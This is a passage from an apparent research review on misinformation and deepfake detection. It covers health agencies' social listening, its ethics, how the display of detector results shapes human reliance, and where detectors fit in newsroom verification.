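| Task | Already do it | Want to, but their tools can't | Want to, but don't know how |
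|---|---|---|---|
| Compare data over time | 68% | 15% | 15% |
| Identify common misinformation narratives | 67% | 14% | 16% |
| Examine how fast themes grow, as well as their volume | 32% | 23% | 36% |
| Identify bots and what they post | 19% | 24% | 48% |
| Filter and analyse duplicated content | 17% | 26% | 46% |

Most respondents could therefore follow a trend, but few could check whether bots or copied posts had caused it. One respondent, whose agency served Black Americans, said staff had to guess users' race because the platforms didn't provide it. Another team tried to build its own tool for collecting Instagram posts, but the site's anti-bot measures blocked it.

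Almost 88% of respondents agreed that combining social-media data with offline and other sources was important, but only 58% said they did so in their analysis. Another 31% said they did not, mainly because they lacked staff. 71% made recommendations based on their analysis. Some health agencies may therefore be acting on social-media counts alone, though the survey doesn't show how often, or whether their recommendations were wrong.

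White and colleagues recruited respondents through WHO's and UNICEF's networks, asked them to pass the survey on, and offered it only in English, so the results may not represent the whole profession. The answers are also self-reports, and a dissatisfied analyst may still follow every alert. None of the studies cited here measured whether health workers act on correct alerts and reject false ones, so researchers cannot calculate reliance scores for this group as they have for lay volunteers.

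### Objections to monitoring

People who post publicly about a vaccine haven't necessarily agreed to let a health ministry study what they write. *Ethical Considerations in Infodemic Management* (Germani, Spitale and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 103 publications, 28 of which raised surveillance and social listening as an ethical issue. Critics worry that a government could also use monitoring software to track dissent, and that people who feel watched will trust health agencies less.

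Doan (2025), in *Social Listening and its Issues*, argues that WHO describes social listening vaguely and inconsistently, and that the practice may include "nudging" people towards certain behaviour as well as listening to them. Doan also warns that it could be used in bad faith, and that misinformation is hard to identify and punish. Classifier errors make identification and punishment harder still. A precision of 45% may be tolerable for estimating a trend, but if officials used the same labels to pursue individuals, more than half of those pursued would have been wrongly labelled.

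Supporters reply that agencies can avoid most of these harms by limiting what they collect and how they use it. Germani and colleagues recommend informed consent wherever possible, clear public explanations, anonymous data, and monitoring only when it is necessary and proportionate. They prefer "active" listening, in which an agency talks to communities, over passively collecting people's posts. They also rule out using social listening to track dissent or control the population. WHO published its own ethical guidance in April 2025, according to the University of Zurich's *IBME Team Members Lead the Development of Just-Released WHO Guidance* (2025).

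Existing systems include some of these safeguards. The public version of EARS provides only anonymous totals, and the Robert Koch Institute rates direct messages to its accounts as a high data-protection risk. But these safeguards depend on the agency that runs the system, so they protect better against careless officials than against hostile ones.

Anonymity also makes monitoring less accurate, because an analyst who sees only totals can't read a sample of posts to check whether a rise is real. One compromise is to let a few trained staff read posts with the names removed. WHO did something similar by giving its own staff and selected partners a private version of EARS with more detailed data.

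Some defenders also argue that ethical monitoring works better in the long run because people trust it more. This is plausible, but Germani and colleagues found only five experimental studies among the 103 publications they reviewed. They wrote the review to support the expert group preparing WHO's guidance, so it isn't an independent assessment of WHO's approach.

### Language models as analysts

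Large language models can classify posts without a keyword list for each subject, and they may cope better with unusual wording. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance* (2025) describes a test by Espinosa and colleagues on 1,000 English-language tweets about vaccination. Four models, including GPT-4, judged the writers' attitudes better than paid crowd workers did, especially when the attitude was negative. But every method, human or automated, did worse on tweets that divided the experts, often because of sarcasm or missing context.

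Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and would probably make fewer plain mistakes, but they can't settle what a post means when even experts read it differently. A health agency could count such posts separately instead of labelling each one "for" or "against", since a rise in ambiguous posts may be a reason to ask people what they mean.

Models may also help sort rumours by type. *Generative AI and health misinformation* (2026) suggests using them to identify recurring stories, such as "secret cures" or "suppressed evidence", instead of only labelling posts true or false. Health workers could then prepare the public for a whole type of rumour. But adoption seems to have been slow. *Natural Language Processing for Digital Health* (2025) calls using language models for this kind of monitoring "still nascent", and *A suite of large language models for public health infoveillance* (2026)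 describes real-time monitoring of social media as limited.

The same technology makes volume a worse guide to opinion, because one person can use it to produce thousands of differently worded posts. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 54 surveyed specialists rated AI-generated text a greater threat in health (5.8 out of 7) than fake images, audio or video (5.0 to 5.1). The differences could be due to chance, and the sample had no separate category for health workers. Still, most social-listening software counts text, and a filter that removes only exact copies would miss differently worded posts.

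Automatic summaries could relieve the overload that EIOS users reported, and Morgan listed them among the planned features. But summaries could also make false rises harder to notice. If a classifier has wrongly grouped jokes about a rumour with the rumour itself, a fluent summary may describe them all as public concern, and an analyst who reads only the summary will have no reason to doubt it.

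## How does the way a result is shown change reliance on it?

A detector can show the same result as the word "fake", a score of 92%, a highlighted patch of skin or a paragraph of reasons. An ideal display would make people follow correct verdicts more often and wrong ones less often. Several displays that researchers have tested instead made people follow both kinds more often, or both less often. Most participants were lay volunteers, and the one experiment described here that included journalists had only 27 journalists.

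### Bare verdicts, percentages and words

A bare verdict such as "fake" is quick to read, which should suit people with little time. But it looks the same whether the detector's score only just reached the threshold or far exceeded it, so users can't give a weak verdict less weight.

A percentage should solve this problem if people know what it means and use it. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) report in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* that people in the deepfake study by Groh and colleagues, described earlier, adjusted their answers only 24% of the time after seeing a model's estimated probability, and changed sides only 12% of the time. Some of these people already agreed with the model, so the figures don't show how often they should have changed their answers.

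Professionals read scores in different ways. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas for *Show Me the Work*. Several said they didn't understand how tools calculated their confidence scores. One asked how a score of 65 differed from one of 74. A Polish fact-checker said that a bare score of 70% would make him more sceptical. An Indian fact-checker found scores reassuring. He said that when he was about 50% sure an item was AI-generated, he became more confident if the tool agreed.

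Five of the ten fact-checkers described using several tools or other checks to settle a doubtful verdict. Warren and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers may do this because each tool provides so little explanation. If the tools share weaknesses, a second score may add less information than fact-checkers expect.

Showing a result in words avoids false precision. With the Verification Assistant's four bands for machine-written text, for example, users don't have to distinguish a score of 65 from one of 74. But one editor may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 85%, and a developer can move the boundary between two bands without users noticing. Warren and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's over-reliance on language models. They also cite evidence that these models are overconfident, so a chatbot may leave out such phrases when users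 most need them.

### The dispute over a score of 70%

Journalists at Princeton's workshop in June 2026 objected to percentages altogether. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that the journalists were more comfortable with a binary answer about whether an image is authentic, and that reporters often can't explain a rating to their audience because they don't know how the tool produced it either. The complaint is reasonable, since a newsroom must either publish a photograph or not, but a binary answer hides which verdicts are doubtful.

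Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 pictures, 100 of them fake, and a detector gives each one a high, middle or low score.

| Score | Fake pictures | Genuine pictures | Chance that a picture is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 5 | 92% |
| Middle | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Low | 10 | 800 | 1% |

In the earlier example, where an error is ten times as bad as a check, an item is worth checking if it has a 10% to 90% chance of being fake. The newsroom should therefore check the 125 pictures with middle scores. If the detector instead labels every high or middle score "fake", only 47% of those labels are right, and the newsroom has to check all 190 pictures labelled "fake". If it labels only the high scores "fake", each "real" label has a 4% chance of being wrong. That seems too low to justify a check, so 40 fakes get through instead of 10.

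One compromise is for the detector to give one of three answers, each linked to an action: treat the picture as fake, check it further, or carry on as if there had been no test. This gives journalists the plain instruction they want and still separates the doubtful cases. But someone has to set and maintain two thresholds instead of one. It also doesn't help with a leaked recording that nobody can check further.

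Another compromise is to explain the percentage as a count, such as "of 100 pictures with this score in our tests, 24 were fake". That would answer the question about 65 and 74. It could still mislead a newsroom that receives a much smaller share of fakes than the test set contained, or that uses a detector whose scores aren't calibrated. It is still unclear whether journalists would make better decisions with counts or with three answers.

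The Polish fact-checker suggested keeping the percentage and adding a reason. He imagined a tool that showed only 70% confidence because its evidence came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. He could then look for a better source, which he would not know to do from the percentage alone.

### Marking the suspicious part

A detector can explain why it flagged a video as fake by marking where it found a flaw. Another Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that she would love to have timestamps and screenshots of suspicious moments, because she doesn't always have the time or expertise to examine a video that closely. She could also show the flaw to readers. Marking the flaw should also help users catch the detector's errors, because they can check whether anything is wrong there.

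The marks in use so far have been less helpful. Josephs and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which highlighting suspicious regions of a video was no better than a written verdict at getting people to engage with a model's advice. In one study, people were right only 63% of the time when working with a model that was right 90% of the time. A mark can also be impossible to interpret. Google's detector highlighted the trees behind some supporters in a car park, but Full Fact could see nothing wrong with the trees.

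Josephs and colleagues tried a much more conspicuous signal. Their software finds likely flaws in a deepfake and exaggerates them, so that the face ripples and warps. In one experiment, half the videos were fake. The 298 volunteers rated how certain they were that a video was fake, then saw either a written verdict or the processed video, and could revise their rating. Volunteers who saw the distorted faces changed their ratings more often than those who read a verdict. They were also more accurate on fakes of medium or high difficulty, though not on easy ones.

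The distortion also helped when fakes were rare. In separate tests without a written verdict, people spotted 73% of ordinary deepfakes when half the videos were fake, but only 55% when one in five was. They had become less willing to call anything fake. They spotted 95% of distorted deepfakes in both cases. This matters for newsrooms, where most videos are probably genuine.

But the signals in these experiments were always correct. If the software wrongly flagged a genuine video, it would make a real person's face ripple, which could look like proof of fakery. People might follow that error more often than they would follow a mistaken "fake" label. A fact-checker also couldn't show readers the rippling face as evidence, because the software has exaggerated the flaw. She would have to find the flaw in the original video, as she would if the software had given her only a timestamp.

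### Written explanations for journalists and lay people

A detector that judges whether an article is true usually has to give its reasons in words. Reading them should help people judge the verdict, since a bad argument can reveal a mistake. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) ran the most relevant test, reported in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*. They recruited 406 people through a crowdsourcing platform and 27 journalists through media outlets that worked with their research institute.

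Each participant judged eight news articles about the environment, crime or gender, taken from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. They rated each article's truthfulness, saw a rating from what they believed was an AI system, and then rated the article again. The researchers had written the system's output themselves and made it wrong about two of the eight articles, one true and one fake.

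Participants saw one of three versions of the system:

- **Rating only.** This version showed the AI's truthfulness rating, with the article's source and date.
- **Highlights.** It added yellow marks on passages relevant to the article's truthfulness, blue-green marks on emotional language, and a readability grade.
- **Written explanation.** It added a short text, instead of highlights, explaining why the article was true or false.

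The table shows accuracy across all three versions. The AI alone was right 75% of the time.

| Participants | Before seeing the AI's output | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The crowdworkers judged about 0.7 more articles out of eight correctly, a statistically significant improvement. The journalists' improvement was not significant, but they had less room to improve because they already judged about seven in eight articles correctly. They were also more accurate than the AI, so following it every time would have reduced their accuracy to 75%. Their small gain therefore doesn't show that they relied on the AI too little.

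Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations improved the performance of lay participants (crowdworkers) but not journalists. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the overall improvement, because the tests they report for each version compare the two groups with each other. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers with highlights (p = 0.02), but not with the rating alone (p = 0.06) or with written explanations (p = 0.32). The last result may mean that explanations helped crowdworkers catch up, but each version had only seven to ten journalists, and a test that small can easily miss a real difference.

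To see how participants responded to the two wrong ratings, the researchers scored how far each person moved towards the AI's answer. Both groups scored lower when the AI was wrong, and journalists followed the wrong ratings much less than crowdworkers did. But the score probably exaggerates people's ability to tell good advice from bad, because anyone whose first answer matched the AI's got the maximum score, and a match is more likely when the AI is correct.

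After seeing the AI's output, both groups still became less accurate on the two articles it had rated wrongly. The researchers had chosen a clearly true and a clearly fake article to make the errors easier to notice, so subtler errors might reduce accuracy more. Journalists who rated their own information skills highly seemed less likely to follow the wrong ratings, but a group of 27 is too small to support a firm conclusion.

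Explanations improved people's opinions of the system more reliably than their decisions. Crowdworkers reported more trust with highlights or written explanations than with the rating alone. The journalists also found both versions with explanations more useful, and reported more trust in them at the end of the experiment. A newsroom that chose a display by asking staff which they preferred could therefore pay for explanations that made no difference to accuracy.

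The articles and the system also differed from what journalists meet at work. People produced both kinds of explanation, drawing on professional fact-checks for the written ones. Schmitt and colleagues call this an idealised version of what software might produce. A real system would sometimes give bad reasons for correct ratings, and it would have no finished fact-check to draw on for a new rumour.

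*Beyond Transparency*, a follow-up by Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), appears to reanalyse the same experiment, since the sample and several test results are identical. It therefore doesn't count as independent confirmation. It reports that the median accuracy of both groups was highest with written explanations, but individual results varied more. The researchers suggest that explanations left more room for individual interpretation. If so, a newsroom's average accuracy could improve while some of its staff did worse. With so few journalists in the sample, though, two or three people could have produced the wider spread.

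In comments reported in *Beyond Transparency*, about 20% of participants who saw only the rating asked how the AI had reached it, compared with 10% of those who saw highlights and 8% of those who saw written explanations. When asked how they usually judge an article, about 69% mentioned the reputation or credibility of its source. They wanted links to the original article and to references for its claims, which highlighted phrases don't provide.

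### Influence without better judgement

An explanation can influence people without making them more accurate. Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, showed 180 Americans 12 political headlines, each with an automated "true" or "false" verdict. One group saw only the verdict. The others also saw one of five kinds of explanation, either graphics of how much each word contributed to the verdict or extracts from social-media comments or news articles. The explanations had limited effects on whether people agreed with the verdict or wanted to share the story, but they made people's judgements more uniform, which the researchers interpret as a sign of reliance.

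Warren and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that explanations made lay people rely too much on wrong predictions. That is hard to reconcile with Lim and Perrault's scoring. They measured agreement with the fact-checker by comparing each answer with the headline's actual truth, which works only if the fact-checker was always right. The more uniform answers then show that the explanations had some influence, but not that it was harmful.

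### A convincing explanation or the evidence itself

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, provide much clearer evidence of over-reliance. Their 80 participants each judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims using Wikipedia and made them hard to verify. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's explanation of whether the claim was true, or both. A final group saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one for the claim and one against it.

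ChatGPT had the same passages and gave the right answer for 78% of the claims. The table shows participants' accuracy separately for claims where ChatGPT's single explanation was right and claims where it was wrong. It splits the results the same way for groups that didn't see that explanation, so that each column compares similar claims.

| What participants saw | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
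|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with one explanation (74%) and with passages (73%), but the explanation took them about one minute per claim and the passages two and a half. When the explanation was wrong, however, people were right only 35% of the time, less often than people who had no help. Many said that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted it.

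Showing people both the passages and the explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy over showing either alone, and it took them 2.7 minutes per claim. Having the evidence on screen therefore didn't reliably protect them from a wrong explanation.

Explanations for both sides did reduce over-reliance, raising accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong. But accuracy fell from 87% to 73% on the claims it had got right. Because ChatGPT was usually right, the change cost about six percentage points overall:

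0.22 × 21 − 0.78 × 14 ≈ −6

ChatGPT could argue persuasively for a falsehood. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT invented that ranking in the explanation supporting the claim, while the opposing explanation correctly put him fifth. Readers had no easy way to tell which explanation to believe.

Whether a single explanation is better than passages depends on how often the model is right. Call that share q. On the figures in the table, the explanation gives higher accuracy when

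0.87q + 0.35(1 − q) > 0.79q + 0.54(1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 70%. The model was GPT-3.5, and current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so explanations from them would probably raise average accuracy more. The remaining mistakes could be harder to catch, however. Among participants who correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in about 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. A better model will do this less often.

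The experiment had only 16 people in each group, and its claims could be checked on Wikipedia. A journalist checking an hour-old rumour may have no such passages to read. ChatGPT was also less accurate when the search missed some of the necessary evidence (68%) than when it found all of it (80%). A fluent explanation doesn't show readers whether evidence is missing.

People may also respond differently to a fact-check depending on what it claims to be based on. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with 291 American adults in *When an AI Says It Is False*. The fact-checker was either a person or an AI, and it examined evidence, looked for typical features of fake news, or used a "black box" method. Participants understood the evidence-based method better than the feature-based one, but it was more likely to make them think that an algorithm lacks human judgement. That belief helped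 predict their trust, as did the belief that algorithms are more objective and precise than people.

A display that people understand well may therefore also remind them what software can't do, which could be useful if it leads them to check the evidence themselves. But Liao and colleagues studied trust, not whether people followed the verdicts.

### The path that fact-checkers want to see

The fact-checkers interviewed by Warren and colleagues wanted to be able to repeat a tool's work. They asked for the sources it had checked, the search terms it had used, its reasons for choosing a source, and the exact passage, sound or video frame behind its verdict. An American journalist said that before using a result, she would still click on every source to make sure the AI had reported it accurately.

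Fact-checkers also have to explain to their readers how they reached a conclusion. A Polish fact-checker described listing every step, down to the page number in a database, so that readers could follow it. Three of the interviewees preferred free tools partly because readers can run them too. A detector's percentage doesn't suit this kind of article unless readers can find out what produced it.

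How much explanation the professionals needed depended on the task. Most were happy to use software that finds claims worth checking even if they didn't know how it works, since it saves time and a bad suggestion does little harm. They wanted much more explanation from software that decides whether a claim is true. They also insisted on primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics and original recordings. Automated systems often use Wikipedia, news reports or existing fact-checks, so even a complete list of a system's sources may not satisfy a professional.

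The interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation has to describe what the software actually did. Some would accept a simple account that readers could understand, even if the tool worked differently inside. The American journalist worried that a tool might make up an account of its method. That worry is more serious when the explanation is the only reason to believe the verdict. A fact-checker can rely on a court record that settles the matter, however the tool found it. But if the tool's only explanation is that a voice sounds unnatural, she needs to know whether that was why it flagged the recording.

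These are ten people's accounts of what they want, and in the experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, journalists found explanations useful but did not become noticeably more accurate. Unlike those explanations, which were mostly text to read, a link to a primary source gives journalists something to check, so it could help even an expert who already judges articles well.

### Stating limits and declining to answer

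Stating a detector's limits should help people trust it on some items and doubt it on others. Seven of the ten fact-checkers wanted to know where a tool came from, and especially what data its developer had trained it on. A Nigerian journalist said that most AI tools he had used couldn't understand African accents. If a voice detector came with a note that its developer had tested it only on British and American speech, he could give less weight to its verdicts on Nigerian recordings.

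But more information isn't always more useful. The American journalist had used a tool that linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, and she doubted that any journalist would understand it. Even a simple figure can have odd effects. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, some participants followed "fake" verdicts more often from the detector with the higher stated false-positive rate.

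A warning about the specific item is probably better than a general one. If a reporter is told that a clip is mostly silent and that the detector is often wrong about silence, she has a reason to find a longer recording. A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies to every verdict, so it doesn't help her decide which ones to doubt. *Beyond Transparency* recommends prompts about a system's limitations, but none of the three versions in its experiment contained one.

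A detector could decline to give a verdict when a file is too poor to analyse. Suppose a detector is right on 80 of 100 items. It gives verdicts on the 70 clearest, of which 63 are right, and returns "cannot tell" for the other 30, of which it would have got 17 right. Its accuracy on the items it answers rises to 90%. Users lose 17 correct verdicts and avoid 13 wrong ones. They benefit if they have time to check those 30 items themselves and get more than 17 (about 57%) right.

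But users may not treat "cannot tell" as neutral. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts made people more likely to believe false headlines. A picture editor could similarly take "cannot tell" to mean that the detector looked for signs of fakery and found none. A vendor could also advertise higher accuracy by having its tool answer "cannot tell" for every difficult item. Customers should therefore ask how often the tool gives an answer, as well as how often its answers are right.

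The message would be more useful if it specified what evidence was missing. Warren and colleagues point out that when fact-checkers can't find the evidence they need, they contact officials or academics. A system that identified the gap could help them decide whom to call. Some of the fact-checkers also publish "unverifiable" verdicts, because readers may benefit from learning that a common belief lacks good evidence.

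### Judging before the verdict appears

Some interfaces hide the detector's verdict until the user has recorded a judgement. This keeps the verdict from influencing the user's first look at an item and makes any disagreement obvious. It can also give the user a specific doubt to investigate, as when an editor writes "the shadows look right, but I can't find the photographer". If she doesn't record her judgement before the detector labels the item fake, she may wrongly remember having suspected it all along.

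In experiments by Schmitt and colleagues and by Josephs and colleagues, every participant who received advice had to make their own judgment first, mainly so that the researchers could measure how people changed their answers. Neither experiment therefore shows whether judging first improved the final decision or how much time it added.

A design that forces people to think before they accept advice is called "cognitive forcing". Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it in 2021 with decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Newsroom staff might therefore dislike the interface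 that best protects against over-reliance, and look for ways around it.

People can also become too attached to their first answer. In the experiment by Josephs and colleagues, participants who were more confident at first were less likely to change their ratings after seeing the model's verdict (a partial correlation of −0.39), while their initial accuracy made almost no difference to whether they changed them. Since the verdicts were always right, some confident people were rejecting help they needed. Asking people to explain their ratings might reduce this problem, because those who can't may realise they are guessing.

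The extra time depends on what the interface requires. Moving a slider takes a few seconds, but it may add little if the user has only glanced at the picture. Searching for an earlier copy first may take much longer, but it gives the user evidence that doesn't depend on the detector. An interface could require that search only when a mistake would be serious, such as before an outlet publicly calls a photograph fake.

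## At what point in the work should a detector be used?

A newsroom can run a detector before anyone has looked at an item, early in the checking, after the other checks, or just before publication. The same detector error does different damage at each point, because different people see it and some have little chance to correct it.

Researchers have tested only a few of these choices, mostly with lay volunteers. They have compared giving people an early verdict with giving them more general help, showing explanations before a first decision with showing them after it, and giving people AI advice with having people and software judge separately. Pre-publication warnings, audit trails and notes to readers are recommendations, but no published study seems to have measured whether they prevent mistakes.

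Princeton CITP's newsroom guide of August 2026 also treats tools as parts of a workflow, in which using different tools at different stages increases confidence. It warns against treating any of them as a definitive classifier of "real" or "fake". The guide lists tools for authenticating and verifying images, audio, video and documents, but CITP has not tested all of them and does not endorse them.

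### Filtering a large volume

Fact-checkers use software as a first filter when they have more material than they can read. For *Fact-Checking Automation* (2024), Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche spent a year studying the Duke Reporters' Lab in the United States and Full Fact in Britain, and interviewed five people there. Before 2019, Full Fact found about 100 checkable claims a day. With its own software, it could review about 100,000. That figure measures how much material the software covers, not how many more falsehoods Full Fact catches.

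When a detector is used as a filter, its false negatives are more likely to go unnoticed, because nobody reads what it leaves out. False positives do less harm, since a person discards them. A Nigerian journalist interviewed by Warren and colleagues had noticed that Full Fact's tool for live debates tended to pick sentences with figures or superlatives such as "highest". If he is right, the tool is more likely to miss false claims that contain neither.

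The best safeguard is to read a random sample of the discarded claims. Suppose a filter discards 10,000 claims a day and 1% of them should have been checked. Someone who reads 100 discarded claims a day will find about one of these daily, and within a few weeks may see what kind of claim the filter misses.

The Duke team built a filter called Squash for live political debates. It turns speech into text, picks out factual claims and searches for earlier fact-checks of similar ones. A journalist approves each match before it appears on viewers' screens. Many matches were poor because the search gave too much weight to particular words or numbers, so the team tried offering a reporter three possible matches to choose from, which was slower. The team also decided to label the results as related fact-checks, since a politician may use nearly the same words to make a different claim. Viewers might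 still assume that any claim without a correction on screen was true.

### An early prompt to look closer

A journalist can also run a detector as soon as an item looks interesting, and treat a flag as a reason to investigate. But the verdict may influence every later check. She may see flaws everywhere if the item was labelled "fake", or hardly look for them if it was labelled "real".

The Verification Assistant reduces this risk by showing other evidence first. As Milner and colleagues describe it, the page starts with matches to known fakes and information about the website, followed by suggested tools for pictures and videos, and later the text classifiers. Some of those classifiers are weak. The one for persuasion techniques averaged about 24 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. In 2025, the software also had errors collecting page content in about 31% of requests,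 so users should check whether an empty result means the tool found nothing or failed to read the page.

In *Keep talking and nobody decides*, Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues had 99 lay volunteers judge social-media posts with help from a chatbot. The chatbot opened either with a verdict on whether the post contained misinformation or with only an offer to help. With the early verdict, volunteers were right 82% of the time, compared with 76% without it, and sent the chatbot slightly fewer messages (1.14 per post instead of 1.29).

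An early verdict can therefore improve lay people's accuracy. But the researchers don't report results for wrong verdicts separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have caught the detector's mistakes. A cautious journalist can do the same basic checks whether or not the detector flags the item.

### A second opinion after ordinary checks

The Associated Press seems to put ordinary verification first. Its verification editor, Barbara Whitaker, says in Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* that her team handles sophisticated fakes as it always has, with standard verification tools, reverse image search and experts. She adds that old giveaways such as extra fingers have disappeared. Digiday relied on her description and did not observe the team at work.

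A journalist who uses the detector last already has evidence of her own, which should help her catch its mistakes. But if she has already made up her mind, she may dismiss a correct flag. If the result matches her view, she may stop checking too soon, as a few journalists did in the DeFake exercises.

The evidence for consulting a detector only after making a first judgment is mixed. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which people followed wrong AI advice less often if they saw the explanation after making a first decision. In its own experiment, that benefit disappeared when the AI explained why its choice was better than the participant's. The researchers suggest that such explanations were more persuasive. A detector that explains why its verdict is better than a journalist's could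 therefore cancel the advantage of consulting it last.

Another safeguard is to keep the journalist and the detector apart, as in the procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated, with a second person to break ties. If all three judgements are independent and the two people are equally accurate, the formula for the procedure's accuracy simplifies to

accuracy = h² + 2h(1 − h)a

where h is each person's accuracy and a is the detector's. Two journalists who are each right 80% of the time would reach 88% with a detector that is right 75% of the time, and 83% with one that is right 60% of the time. With a detector no better than a coin toss, they would be right 80% of the time, the same as one journalist alone, and the second journalist would have to look at half the items.

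It also matters who the second person is. For the least accurate third of participants, a highly accurate tiebreaker made the procedure 17 points better than showing them the AI's advice. A newsroom could therefore save its best verifier for disputed items, though no one in the underlying experiments worked under newsroom deadlines.

### A warning before publication

Press Gazette and Flip-Pay, a Dublin software company, have launched a tool called Made by Humans. It works inside a publisher's content management system and automatically warns editors when something they are about to publish shows signs of AI. Pangram checks the text, and a company called Identifai checks pictures, video and audio. Press Gazette is the first publication to try it.

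An automatic warning works even when nobody remembers to check. But most items at this stage are genuine, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Identifai reports 99.8% accuracy on images in its own tests. If that means it flags 0.2% of genuine pictures, an outlet that publishes 1,000 pictures a day, one of them fake, would get about two false warnings for each correct one, and editors might soon dismiss them all. Text should produce fewer false warnings if Pangram's claim of one false positive in 10,000 holds up. At that rate, an outlet publishing 100 human-written articles a day would get a false warning about every 100 days.

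Editors may also assume that a story is safe to publish if no warning appears. Press Gazette mentions the fake freelancer Margaux Blanchard in explaining why publishers need the tool, but both detectors that Wired tried rated her story as probably human-written, so they would not have triggered a warning. Publishers should keep checking who their contributors are. They could also require a second editor to give a reason before anyone overrides a warning, which would make it harder to dismiss warnings out of habit.

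In Press Gazette's survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 95% thought publishers should flag AI-generated content to readers. And 87% thought a "human-made" guarantee would increase readers' trust, though this is a guess about readers by people in the industry. Publishers that use Made by Humans can earn a website badge meant to show readers and advertisers that they use AI responsibly.

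Other companies also stand to gain from newsrooms' fears. Identifai counted 3,165 deepfake incidents in March 2026, up from four in January 2020, and one of its advisers told Digiday that journalists can't cope without tools. Avid's *The Newsroom That Publishes a Fake First Doesn't Get a Second Chance* (2026) argues that newsrooms will drop any check outside their main system when a deadline approaches. This is plausible, but Avid sells newsroom systems. It can be hard to find out who profits. Reuters Institute's *Who owns the AI tools journalists use?* reports on a study of 100 companies whose tools journalists commonly use. The study found that more than two-thirds were not open enough about matters such as ownership and finances.

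### One suspect video

Gazis and colleagues describe newsroom verification as combining evidence about a file's source, spread, metadata, internal consistency and context. An invented case shows where a detector fits in. A reader sends a regional newspaper a 40-second video in which a water company's tanker appears to empty sewage into a river at night.

The journalist first asks who filmed the video, and requests the original file and anything else the person shot that night. If the video is already online, she looks for the first account to post it and checks what else that account has posted, as a PolitiFact reporter quoted by GIJN recommends. If a colleague has already run a detector and it flagged the video, she has more reason to insist on the original, but she shouldn't conclude that the sender is lying.

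She then uses still frames to search for earlier copies. If the same clip appeared in another country three years ago, the reader's account is false and she can stop, whatever a detector shows. If she finds a similar clip without the company's logo, a flag from the detector is a reason to compare the two closely.

Next she checks the place and time by comparing the railings and the bend in the river with street-level photographs, and the water level with that day's records. A chatbot may suggest a location, but GIJN warns that a person still has to verify it. A match makes it less likely that someone generated the whole scene, though they could have added the tanker to real footage. If a detector flags the video, she should now examine the tanker. She should give little weight to a "real" verdict, because video detectors are especially bad at noticing altered objects.

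She looks for a provenance record in the file as it arrived, since newsroom software may remove it. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation whose photo-import software stripped the records until the vendor fixed it. The organisation's publishing system still doesn't support them. A valid record from a camera would be good evidence against a detector's flag, although a camera will also sign a recording of a screen. This file has no record, and she can conclude almost nothing from that.

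By now she thinks there is a 20% chance that the video is fake. She runs a detector about as accurate as the best commercial video tool in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. A "fake" result would raise her estimate to about 48%, enough to justify paying an outside expert, and a "real" result would lower it to about 7%. Neither result would prove whether the video is fake.

A forensic analyst can look for signs that someone inserted the tanker. Young and colleagues regard detectors as important tools for such experts, who know how the tools can fail and how to question their results. If the doubt is about what the tanker is doing, a drainage engineer may be more useful. If a detector flags the tanker, that is a reason to call the analyst first.

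The journalist and her editor then ask the water company for a response and decide what to publish. If the company admits that its tanker was there, the flag hardly matters. If the company denies it and the analyst is unsure, the flag is a good reason to hold the video and keep reporting on the river, but it is too weak to justify an article calling the video fake.

If they publish the video, they can add a note explaining how they established the location and what they couldn't confirm. Schellmann and colleagues recommend this and cite the New York Times, which explained how it had assessed a photograph Donald Trump had shared of Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs. The note should mention the detector if its result affected the decision, so readers can judge whether relying on it was justified.

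### When two tools disagree

Detectors often disagree. In the July 2026 test of 100 difficult images described earlier, Neural Defend flagged 77 of the 79 fakes and Hive missed 55, so they disagreed on at least 53. Lin and colleagues also found large differences between commercial tools on political deepfakes, and encourage readers to consider more than which tool ranks best.

When two tools give conflicting results, the journalist should first check that both tested the same file for the same thing. A watermark check may correctly find that AI processed a picture, while a classifier correctly finds that AI did not generate the scene. One tool may also have received the original and the other a compressed copy.

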